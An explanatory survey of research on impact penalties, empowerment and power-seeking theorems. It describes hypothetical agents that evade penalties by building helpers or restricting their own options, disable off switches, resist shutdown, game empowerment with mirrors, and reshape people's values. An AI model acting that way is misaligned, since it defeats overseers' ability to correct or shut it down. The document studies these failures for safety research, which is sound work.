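The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary functions were enough. If abilities at different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw a huge number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't wedge the crate in the corner". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that these abilities are correlated, so an agent that gets worse at one goal usually gets worse at many others.

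A rough calculation shows how this can happen even when the goals are random. With γ close to 1, the agent's success at a random goal depends mainly on the highest-scoring state it can reach and stay in. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. If pushing the crate into the corner cuts the number of reachable states from 100 to 10, the average best score falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The same average drop applies to every random goal, so a handful of them is usually enough to detect the loss.

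The same calculation suggests that these random goals will work less well in large worlds. If an action cuts the number of reachable states from 100,000 to 10,000, the agent again loses nine tenths of its options, but the average best score falls only from 0.99999 to 0.9999, a drop of less than 0.01%. The calculation ignores travel time, which would also affect the Q-values, but it still gives designers working on larger problems a reason to want auxiliary goals with more structure.

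### A larger world

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. In three of the four tasks it earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked places, and in the other for removing red cells. The grid also contained fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been without the agent.

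The world had billions of states, so if each had been assigned a random number, the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn the Q-values. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. This number had no intended meaning and served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. This version compared each action with one step of inaction and left out the scale.

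The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Grow grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Grow grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

The researchers also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. It earned less reward than AUP on all four tasks. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward, because the grid kept changing regardless of what the agent did. On two of the three static tasks, however, it caused fewer side effects than AUP. In a static world, a penalty on any change is close to the researchers' measure of side effects.

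AUP earned more partly because it barely penalised changes that the agent could easily reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a bound on this. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps. Then its ability to pursue any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.97, the value used in SafeLife, the penalty is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 8.8 for a change that takes ten, and about 33 for an irreversible change. The agent could therefore move crates out of its way with little penalty.

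In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight did worse. The researchers did not know why. They also did not expect a penalty to raise the reward, and they suggest that the random auxiliary goal may have guided the agent's learning by accident. If so, some of the benefit might not carry over to other tasks. When λ rose to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Another version, which took a random combination of pixels as its auxiliary reward, cut side effects by 48% where new cells appeared at random but made little difference elsewhere.

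In the main comparison, the researchers evaluated each agent on the grids it had trained on. In a separate test with a new grid for every episode, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty, and one setting reduced them substantially without losing reward. None of the tasks had an off switch, so the researchers did not test the situation in which the one-step comparison had failed before.

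### Building a helper

The agents in these experiments could not build or program anything. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures, argued in 2020 that a more capable agent could leave its own abilities unchanged and create another agent to do the work.

His clearest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). A robot in a very long corridor earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the way contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage robots from gaining this power, the designer adds one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that no path leads to. Only a robot that can teleport could reach it, so the auxiliary Q-value measures how close the robot is to a glowing square.

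A robot two moves from a glowing square needs three steps to reach the red button. If the auxiliary reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the auxiliary value there is 0.9³, or about 0.73. One move closer it is 0.81, and one move further away it is 0.66. If the penalty weight λ is large enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest glowing square, which keeps the value at 0.73.

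Now suppose that parts for a second robot are lying nearby. The robot builds a helper from them while staying two moves from a glowing square. Throughout the work, its quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the square and teleport, so the value stays at 0.73 and there is no penalty. Once the helper is running, the robot never acts again, and the penalty stays at zero because it compares the robot's actions with doing nothing. The helper then steps onto the glowing square and teleports to the blue button. Building the helper is worthwhile for the robot if the walk would have taken about three steps longer than the building.

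Turner replied that solving this was "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He considered it a flaw in how AUP measures the agent's power rather than evidence that designers must specify human values. He thought a better formula might fix it.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong considers whether switching the helper on would itself incur a penalty, since the helper could interfere with the robot. The robot can avoid this penalty by programming the helper to stand still for its first two turns, which leaves the robot's own route to the red button open for long enough to keep the value constant. Simulating several steps ahead is a better repair. If the simulation assumes that the robot does nothing, and the robot does nothing in reality, the helper cannot behave well in the simulation and differently in reality. But this restricts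 the helper less than AUP restricts the robot. AUP penalizes the robot for *becoming able* to reach the red button more easily, while the helper may acquire any ability, provided it does not use it to change what the robot could achieve.

The agent doesn't strictly need a helper to lower the penalty. Armstrong's general point is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the short route to the blue button runs past a red button that the robot could reach by turning aside. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the short route without becoming better able to reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty for passing close to it.

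Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the robot has only one set of legs and gives them to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by keeping a helper that would fetch the button's reward on command, but then it still has the ability. Armstrong concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than these penalties are meant to allow, but not weaker. He thinks this undermines AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit the agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to keep the agent able to reach many states.

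Turner's proposed fix was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to pursue its own task. An agent usually seeks power because power makes it better able to do its task, and this penalty discourages that gain in ability. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent disabled the switch only when the penalty weight λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the earlier one-step version disabled it at any weight up to 1.

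Armstrong found a way round this as well. The robot programs the helper to hold it still for one turn if construction finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value, so building adds nothing to the penalty. When the helper is ready, the robot does nothing from then on, as before. Turner largely accepted that an agent could undermine AUP if it could restrict its own future actions, but he did not think this made the approach unworkable, because earlier objections had turned out to be design problems that researchers could solve. The repair also loses much of the original purpose, because a robot whose task has nothing to do with vases is no better at that task after breaking one and so incurs no penalty.

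Armstrong's examples have one or two auxiliary goals, and a larger set would put more constraints on a helper. He replies that a capable agent would also have far more ways to satisfy those constraints, and that it only needs to make the penalty smaller than it would be if the agent did the work itself. For a software agent, creating a helper may also be as simple as starting another program. The argument does not apply to an agent too limited to plan this, but such an agent is also less dangerous even without a penalty.

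### Whose abilities count

Even without a helper, AUP measures what the agent could achieve, which may be much more than people could. Suppose an agent has administrator rights over a company's shared drive and revokes everyone else's access because this speeds up its work. It can restore their access in one step, so the bound above guarantees that its auxiliary Q-values hardly change, but the staff cannot open their files. Adding "staff can open their files" to the auxiliary goals would not help, because the agent could still achieve that goal at any time, even though it has no reason to do so.

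Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the SafeLife paper that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary values. Their method does not model any other agent, so it is easy to apply but does not separately measure what people can do. A commenter on Armstrong's fuller post saw the same difficulty in assigning responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, the blame depends on his age and much else, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. The commenter expected that a robust measure would also have to include details of its environment. Turner called responsibility a red herring and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. That evidence does not settle the matter, because SafeLife contains no people whom an agent could lock out, and the agent cannot build helpers there.

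Others doubted that any impact measure would be simple enough to be useful. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), an online discussion among researchers, contributors argued that harmful side effects in the real world are too complicated to define without help from people. With that help, designers might be able to teach the agent human values directly instead of using a penalty. One contributor noted that AUP seems to avoid some of this difficulty by aiming only to prevent catastrophic side effects. An agent that cannot gain much power cannot take much away from people, though it may still do minor damage, such as breaking a vase. But this defence works only if the penalty limits the agent's real power, which the helper argument gives reason to doubt.

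In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner concedes that he has no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. He also restates the problem as a game in which an AI starts without knowing its objective and a person communicates it later. Until then, the best the AI can do is act to perform well on average over the objectives the person might choose. This is close to the forest planner's problem. Somebody has to decide which objectives are plausible and how likely each one is, which was hard to see when the auxiliary goals were random.

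### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

By October 2024, Turner thought his work on low-impact agents had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected progress to come from robots and simulated games, but it came from language models. He wrote that it was hard to imagine a robot breaking vases because it took "clean the room" too literally if the system controlling it understood language. He thought AUP might still help train agents to check with their users before taking high-impact actions, although asking the agents to check might be enough.

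*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a more theoretical proposal, includes a version of AUP as one of five terms. In order of priority, the terms are deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The impact term adapts AUP to agents that are unsure what state the world is in. It compares the average auxiliary score the agent expects before an action with the one it expects afterwards. The off switch has its own, higher-priority term, so its protection does not depend on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses.

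Nayebi sets the weights so that the smallest impact that counts outweighs the greatest possible gain on the task. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest such impact is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. In the original AUP, by contrast, a large enough task reward can always outweigh the damage. The drawback of Nayebi's strictness is that, in the one-round version of the model, the best policy is always to wait for a person's approval before acting.

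The proof for longer tasks also covers agents that create other agents, so it addresses part of the situation Armstrong described. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned each term with only a small error. Nayebi notes that the remaining difficulty is learning the terms accurately enough. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules after an attacker has modified it.

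*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty much closer to the original. The agent imagines situations, estimates Q-values in them, and loses reward if its action lowers those values below what they would be after one step of inaction. It is not penalized for raising them, which allows it to make helpful changes, but the same choice led AUP agents to disable their off switch in 2019.

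The tendency of heavily penalised agents to do nothing has also reappeared. *RLVP* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with penalties for violations that a program can verify. Training agents on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the task reward as the main incentive, penalising only what the agent does, not what it fails to do, and adding a reward for complying with a rule. This approach requires designers to specify the violations themselves, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

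Researchers can also let a language model specify the safety constraints itself. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model reason about possible constraints before it acts, then generate and recombine candidate actions to find ones that satisfy them. The method requires no further training. When GPT-4, by then an old model, repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, the method reduced the growth in their toxicity by 39%. It relies on what the model has already learned about harm and does not measure anyone's options.

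*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of tool-using agents by testing finished systems. They have used simulated tools to reveal risky actions, or asked models to recognise a dangerous sequence of steps. The paper instead tries to improve behaviour by training models with examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user which contact they meant when the request was unclear.

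## An agent that keeps its own options open

Attainable utility preservation is meant to keep an agent's abilities steady while the agent does some other job. An agent that pursues empowerment maximises those abilities instead, and measuring empowerment requires no list of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as an objective for any animal or robot and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They had noticed that players of the board game Othello do well to seek positions with more available moves, and that people with no particular plan can still benefit from money or status. To apply this idea to any body in any environment, they considered only how an agent's actions affect what it later senses.

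### Actions as signals

The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel, such as a telephone line, and a receiver gets a possibly distorted version of it. Mutual information is the number of bits that the received signal reveals, on average, about the original. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. For an action A and a later sensor reading S, the formula is

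I(A; S) = Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the chance that reading s follows, and p(s) is how often s occurs overall.

Suppose a robot controls a switch and its camera sees a lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, and the robot chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the image reveals 1 bit about its choice. If the robot chooses "on" nine times in ten, the image reveals only 0.47 bits, because the choice was more predictable. Channel capacity doesn't depend on how often the robot actually makes each choice. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing could achieve, so the capacity here is 1 bit even if the robot never touches the switch. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect on the lamp, it is zero.

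Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's next n actions to its sensor reading n steps later:

Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways of choosing the sequence of actions. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this makes it a property of the agent's state, environment and available actions, not of what the agent actually does. An agent usually maximises empowerment by going to states where it is high. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), an agent can also raise it by changing itself or its surroundings.

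### A grid, a box and a maze

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues began with an infinite open grid on which an agent can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, or 5 for one step and 61 for five. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits for five.

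They then put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment for every starting cell:

| Box | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent near it can reach as few as 58 cells. It blocks them whether or not the agent can sense it, so both entries in the first row are the same. A pushable box blocks no paths, and if the agent can sense it, two routes to the same cell count as different outcomes when they leave the box in different places. In the best position, the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own location and the box's. If the agent cannot sense the box, pushing it doesn't change what the agent senses, and the number of outcomes is the same as on the empty grid. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore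 be indifferent to a vase that it can neither sense nor bump into.

In a maze of 100 cells, the agent could reach 11 cells in five moves from the worst starting point and 46 from the best. With ten moves, most cells with high empowerment had a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues expected empowerment and average distance to diverge if the maze contained a predator. Once the predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect and empowerment falls to zero, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the predator.

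Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that states with high empowerment are central in a precise sense, though not necessarily in the physical middle of the map. In one of their grids, a key at the top of a corridor opens more areas. The agent fetches the key, then goes to the middle of everything it can now enter.

### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

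An agent with five actions to choose from at each step has about 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences and 95 trillion twenty-step sequences. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) notes that the amount of computation needed for a direct calculation grows exponentially with the horizon, so larger problems require approximations.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses an approximation suited to machines that move continuously. It treats the effect of the actions as linear, adds random noise to the sensor and limits how forcefully the agent can act. The capacity is then the sum of ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) over independent directions of control. A direction whose signal has 15 times the power of the noise contributes 2 bits. A procedure called water-filling divides the available force among the directions,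 giving more to those that respond best. Without noise, the sensor could read a position with unlimited precision and the capacity would be infinite.

Another approximation counts skills instead of sequences of actions. A skill here is a way of behaving that reacts to events, such as "dribble the ball to the left". In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an agent on many skills at once, together with a classifier that has to identify the skill from where the agent started and where it later was. If the classifier could always tell eight equally common skills apart, the agent's empowerment would be at least 3 bits. A second policy then learns to move to places from which the classifier identifies skills accurately.

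They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with resources, tools and monsters. Without any reward from the game, the agent reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. It collected materials and built a crafting table, which it used to make tools. It also fought off zombies and, early in training, walled itself in with plants and tables at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complex.

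### Having many paths and using them

*Causal Entropic Forces*, a 2013 physics paper by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, describes a hypothetical force that produces similar behaviour. The force pushes a system towards states from which its possible future paths are most varied. The variety is measured by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which path occurs. In the paper's simulations, a particle moved to the middle of its box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. Unlike empowerment, this measure includes variety that comes from chance. If a room throws its occupant into one of eight places at random at every step, the paths have an entropy of 3 bits per step, but the occupant's empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect where it lands.

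Both measures reward an agent for having many futures available. The maximum occupancy principle rewards it for using them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

H is entropy, α weights variety in the agent's actions, and β weights variety in their results. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that forever chooses among four actions with equal probability earns 2 bits per step, for a discounted total of 20. An agent with the same four actions that always takes the first earns nothing. A dead agent also earns nothing, so this objective too gives the agent a reason to survive.

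The researchers compared the objectives in a four-room building with food in one corner of each room. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. The empowerment maximiser went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, because the middle offered the most options and the agent had no reason to use them. The maximum-occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. On a cart with a pole, the empowerment maximiser kept the pole near upright, while the maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. When a cat chased a simulated mouse around an obstacle, the maximum-occupancy mouse ran equally often in both directions, whereas a mouse rewarded for survival ran clockwise nine times in ten.

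This is closer to Carse's idea of playing in order to continue. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat food as a means to keep moving. But variety can also come from useless noise. When they made one room scatter agents at random, an agent with a positive β could spend much of its time there. A higher discount factor reduced this, because a far-sighted agent gave more weight to the risk of not finding food. Setting β to zero removes the reward for random results, but the agent is still rewarded as much for varied fidgeting as for anything a person would find worthwhile.

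### Options and power

The main safety objection to all of these objectives is that an agent with more options has more power. Being shut down has the same effect on empowerment as being killed by a predator, since the agent's actions no longer make any difference. An empowerment maximiser therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, keep out people who might interfere and collect any tool that lets it do more, and the formula does not subtract what other people lose as a result.

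The instrumental convergence hypothesis predicts similar behaviour from agents with ordinary goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this hypothesis into theorems about MDPs. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

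V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can obtain under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that can only stay switched off has a POWER of 1/2. A robot that can settle either where it is or next door has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

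Suppose a robot can let staff switch it off, or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order. A patient robot accepts shutdown only if shutdown is worth 3, which is true in two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms and 100 different values, it would accept in only 1% of the orders. The proof works by swapping rewards in any reward function that makes shutdown best. Exchanging the rewards for shutdown and a room produces a reward function that makes staying on best.

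Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by considering every possible rearrangement of a reward function's values over the states. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another leaves, and perhaps more, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for any reward function and any discount factor, but environments rarely have the exact symmetry it requires. The result about shutdown applies more widely, but it assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with a discount factor of zero looks only at the next state, so it has no such preference for keeping options open.

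Seeking POWER is not always optimal, so the theorems are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road keeps three destinations open and another keeps only two, but the second is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. They also acknowledge limits. The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite, fully observed worlds, and real agents are rarely optimal. By their definition, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. Counting rearrangements treats them all as equally likely, but designers try to choose good rewards. The theorems also do not establish when an agent's power comes at the expense of others.

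The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even randomly chosen desires favour choices that leave more options later, but found no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. He thought the biases he did find only weakly supported predictions of catastrophe.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extended the theorems beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that people can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the goal. Most settings of the parameter lead to power-seeking, and the proportion rises with the power at stake. Later in 2022, however, Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it and doesn't necessarily become the agent's goal. If that is right, a theorem about maximising reward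 may not describe the agents that training produces. Turner has since objected to people citing his results as though they applied to trained systems.

These criticisms matter much less for an agent built to maximise empowerment. They are doubts about whether an ordinary goal would lead to power-seeking, but this agent's designer has made wide control the goal.

Amodei and others (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested penalizing empowerment instead of rewarding it, to discourage agents from putting themselves in a position to have large effects. They also saw two problems with this. The penalty would be small for an agent with a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes, because the choice to press it or not counts as only one bit of empowerment. A penalty might also lead an agent to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

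### Mirrors, echoes and tiny movements

In another counterexample from Amodei and others, somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does. The agent's empowerment is then at its maximum, although the agent has hardly affected anything. A mirror or an echo has the same effect, because it returns the agent's actions to its sensors.

Suppose the agent on the open grid has a small screen that can show 1,024 patterns, and a mirror in one cell lets the agent's camera read the screen. Away from the mirror, the agent can produce 61 readings in five steps. If it starts at the mirror, it can produce 1,024 readings there and 60 more by moving to other cells, for a total of 1,084, or about 10.1 bits. The agent therefore games the measure by staying within reach of the mirror.

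Movements too small to matter can have the same effect. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, an agent can have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills whose results are all arbitrarily close together. If a robot can hold its hand in 1,024 recognisable positions within a single millimetre, it has 10 bits of empowerment. But if its reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best of these positions is worth at most 0.001 more than the worst. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot and measured control over its whole body, the classifier in one version of the method relied on tiny disturbances, and the estimate of control rose without any meaningful behaviour.

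Their main defence was to choose which variables count. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, because otherwise the agent might have treated lowering its own health as a useful skill. When they counted everything about the four-legged robot, including its joints and position, it went to the middle of the arena. When they counted only the position of a ball, the robot went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. This works, but somebody has to decide what matters, and empowerment was attractive partly because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary. Sensor noise is another partial defence. It makes tiny movements harder to tell apart, but it doesn't help with a mirror that gives a clear reflection.

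POWER handles the mirror differently, because seeing a pattern adds nothing to POWER unless some goal rewards it. Empowerment and POWER can also disagree when no one is gaming either measure. Suppose one door lets the agent choose reliably between two rooms. Another offers three rooms, but the agent reaches the one it chooses only 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. The first door gives 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0.83. But if the rooms have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 0.67 behind the first door and 0.69 behind the second. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average success at random goals. But the state with the higher guarantee is not always the better one, as in this example. POWER avoids this problem only by averaging over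 goals, which someone also has to choose.

### Being changed by what one observes

Empowerment covers only half of the exchange between an agent and its environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines the other half, plasticity, as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions. An agent that follows a fixed script has no plasticity. One side's influence is the other side's responsiveness, so if Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. The more chips Bob has, the more bets he can make, and the more Alice has to respond to.

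Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time cannot add up to more than a fixed amount. Suppose an agent has four possible actions, which carry at most 2 bits each, and eight possible observations, which carry at most 3 bits each. The smaller of the two sets the limit, which is about 20 bits over ten steps. If the agent's empowerment is 15 bits, its plasticity can be at most 5. In the extreme case where past observations fully determine every action, the actions add no new information, and in this sense the agent has no empowerment.

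The theorem does not show that an empowered agent cannot respond to correction. It concerns the influence an agent actually exerts, whereas Klyubin and colleagues measured the most it could exert. An instruction to stop may also need only one bit, which leaves nearly all of the 20 for other things. In a 2026 talk, according to Hadi's account, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Abel stressed that an agent well below the limit can increase either quantity without reducing the other. It can also alternate between influencing its surroundings and learning from the results.

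Maximising plasticity instead would not be safe either. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, built agents that do this. In their smallest test, with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with 0.92 bits of plasticity out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where its actions worked reliably or to one that moved it about at random. It chose the random room, where there was always something new to respond to.

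In the discussion after Abel's talk, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that children seek *gains* in empowerment. A child who has mastered a toy gets bored and moves on, whereas an empowerment maximiser would stay with whatever it controls best. She also suggested that a caregiver is someone who tries, over many years, to increase someone else's empowerment.

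## An assistant that widens one person's options

Like a caregiver, a machine could maximise someone else's empowerment instead of its own. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Salge and Polani explored this idea in 2017. This is appealing because the assistant could help without knowing what the person wants. For example, a robot that clears boxes off a staircase helps the residents whether they are going up to bed or down to the kitchen.

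Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) goes much further, arguing that an AI more capable than people would be safe if it simply empowered them.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from the instrumental convergence hypothesis. Someone who wants to found a school and someone who wants to sail round the world both benefit from health, money, knowledge and allies. The further in the future their goals are, the more similar their early plans will be. Cannell states this as a limit: as the discount factor approaches 1, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that maximises what the person values, for a wide class of values.

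Cannell expects any advanced AI to use some approximation of empowerment in its own planning, because power helps with almost any aim. He also expects it to model itself and people, since it has to predict what they will all do. Such an AI could estimate how much influence it and each person would have in any future it predicts. A selfish AI would use the estimate for itself as its objective, and an altruistic one would use the estimates for people, but the rest of the design could stay the same.

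Cannell concludes that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. He thinks such a model would be fragile, because values change over time and any error in the model would grow. Power, however, is useful whatever values people end up with. He compares the result to the golden rule, because the AI does for a person what it would want done if it were that person and planned far ahead.

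Cannell accepts that if nearly all long-term aims require the same first steps, an altruistic AI will also begin by gathering power for itself, which will make it very hard to distinguish from a selfish one by its words or actions. He suggests examining the AI's internal workings and testing it in closed simulations.

He also presents the argument as four statements, at least one of which must be true: instrumental convergence is false, empowerment is not useful to an advanced AI, such an AI will not model itself and others, or altruistic and selfish AI differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. A commenter replied that all four could be false. That seems right, because even if an AI values power and understands people well, its designers might fail to direct its objective at the right people or to measure their power correctly.

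Measuring another person's power is hard because a naive measure counts outcomes the person wouldn't know how to bring about. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure counts that money as already theirs. He therefore wants the measure to include only what a person could realistically work out. Another commenter imagined an AI that puts someone in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no way to direct it. Similarly, a lift with 16 buttons for 16 floors gives a passenger 4 bits of empowerment even if the buttons are unlabelled.

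In the discussion under the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, split the proposal into three claims and had doubts about each. The first was that an advanced AI would have a robust concept of empowerment. Byrnes had no idea how somebody should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He expected an AI that had learned the concept from everyday examples to be equally lost in unfamiliar situations, so he thought designers should write down a formula and teach it explicitly. Cannell answered that empowerment would be the AI's core objective, computed from its model of the world, rather than a learned concept.

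Byrnes's second doubt was whether training would produce an AI that wants to empower people. Someone who is distressed to learn that another person is helpless can relieve that distress by helping, by avoiding the thought, or by deciding that the person doesn't matter. A training signal based on the distress might produce any of these responses. Cannell replied that his essay did not claim to solve this and that the designers of a selfish AI would face the same problem.

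### Spending what one has saved

The third doubt was whether an AI that succeeded in maximising people's empowerment would be good for them. Byrnes agreed with another commenter, Charlie Steiner, that people use up their options on things they enjoy, and that an AI that maximised only their options would try to prevent this.

Suppose an assistant measures a person's options by the base-2 logarithm of the euros in their bank account. With 1,000 euros, the score is 9.97 bits. If the person spends 100 euros on an excellent meal, the score falls to 9.81, and their enjoyment of the meal adds nothing to it. The assistant can protect the score by discouraging the purchase, or by making the person stop wanting expensive meals.

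Steiner was more worried about the second possibility. Whatever somebody wanted at first, the AI would gain by turning them into someone who wants only power. He compared people with different values to rivers that all flow into the same ocean. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that has Monday to work on a person's behalf. It could spend the day acquiring resources to hand over on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry. Both would leave the person better at getting resources from Tuesday onwards, and Byrnes did not see how the formula would favour the first.

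Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would do better to produce wealth itself than to remake a person into someone who could. He added that it would have to keep the person recognisably the same, or it would no longer be empowering that person. But he admitted that the AI might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own. In doing so he granted much of Steiner's point, since a person who has become patient enough will keep putting off the meal.

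His main reply was that empowerment is a good bound only on the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title says "almost". For the short-term part, the AI would use a model of human values learned from people, which he thought would be much easier to build than a model of their long-term values.

That change makes the proposal more reasonable, but somebody now has to decide how the AI should weigh one part against the other. Cannell suggests matching the AI's discount rate to people's own. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year and a euro always buys the same amount of enjoyment. At a discount factor of 0.96, a euro kept for a year is worth 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008 times a euro spent now, so the AI recommends waiting, this year and every year after. At 0.95 the figure is 0.9975, and the AI recommends spending everything immediately. People spend some and save some, partly because they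 enjoy the tenth expensive meal in a month less than the first, and a measure of options doesn't include such facts about what they value.

The model of short-term values may also have to cover more than it first seems. A person might save for twenty years to buy a house with a garden, but sitting in that garden is a short-term pleasure. If most long-term aims end in short-term pleasures like this one, the model has to include most of what people care about.

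In a later exchange, Cannell suggested an AI that maximises people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, regardless of how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem he had raised. Until that date, the AI would still have a reason to discourage spending, unless the learned model of short-term values outweighed that reason.

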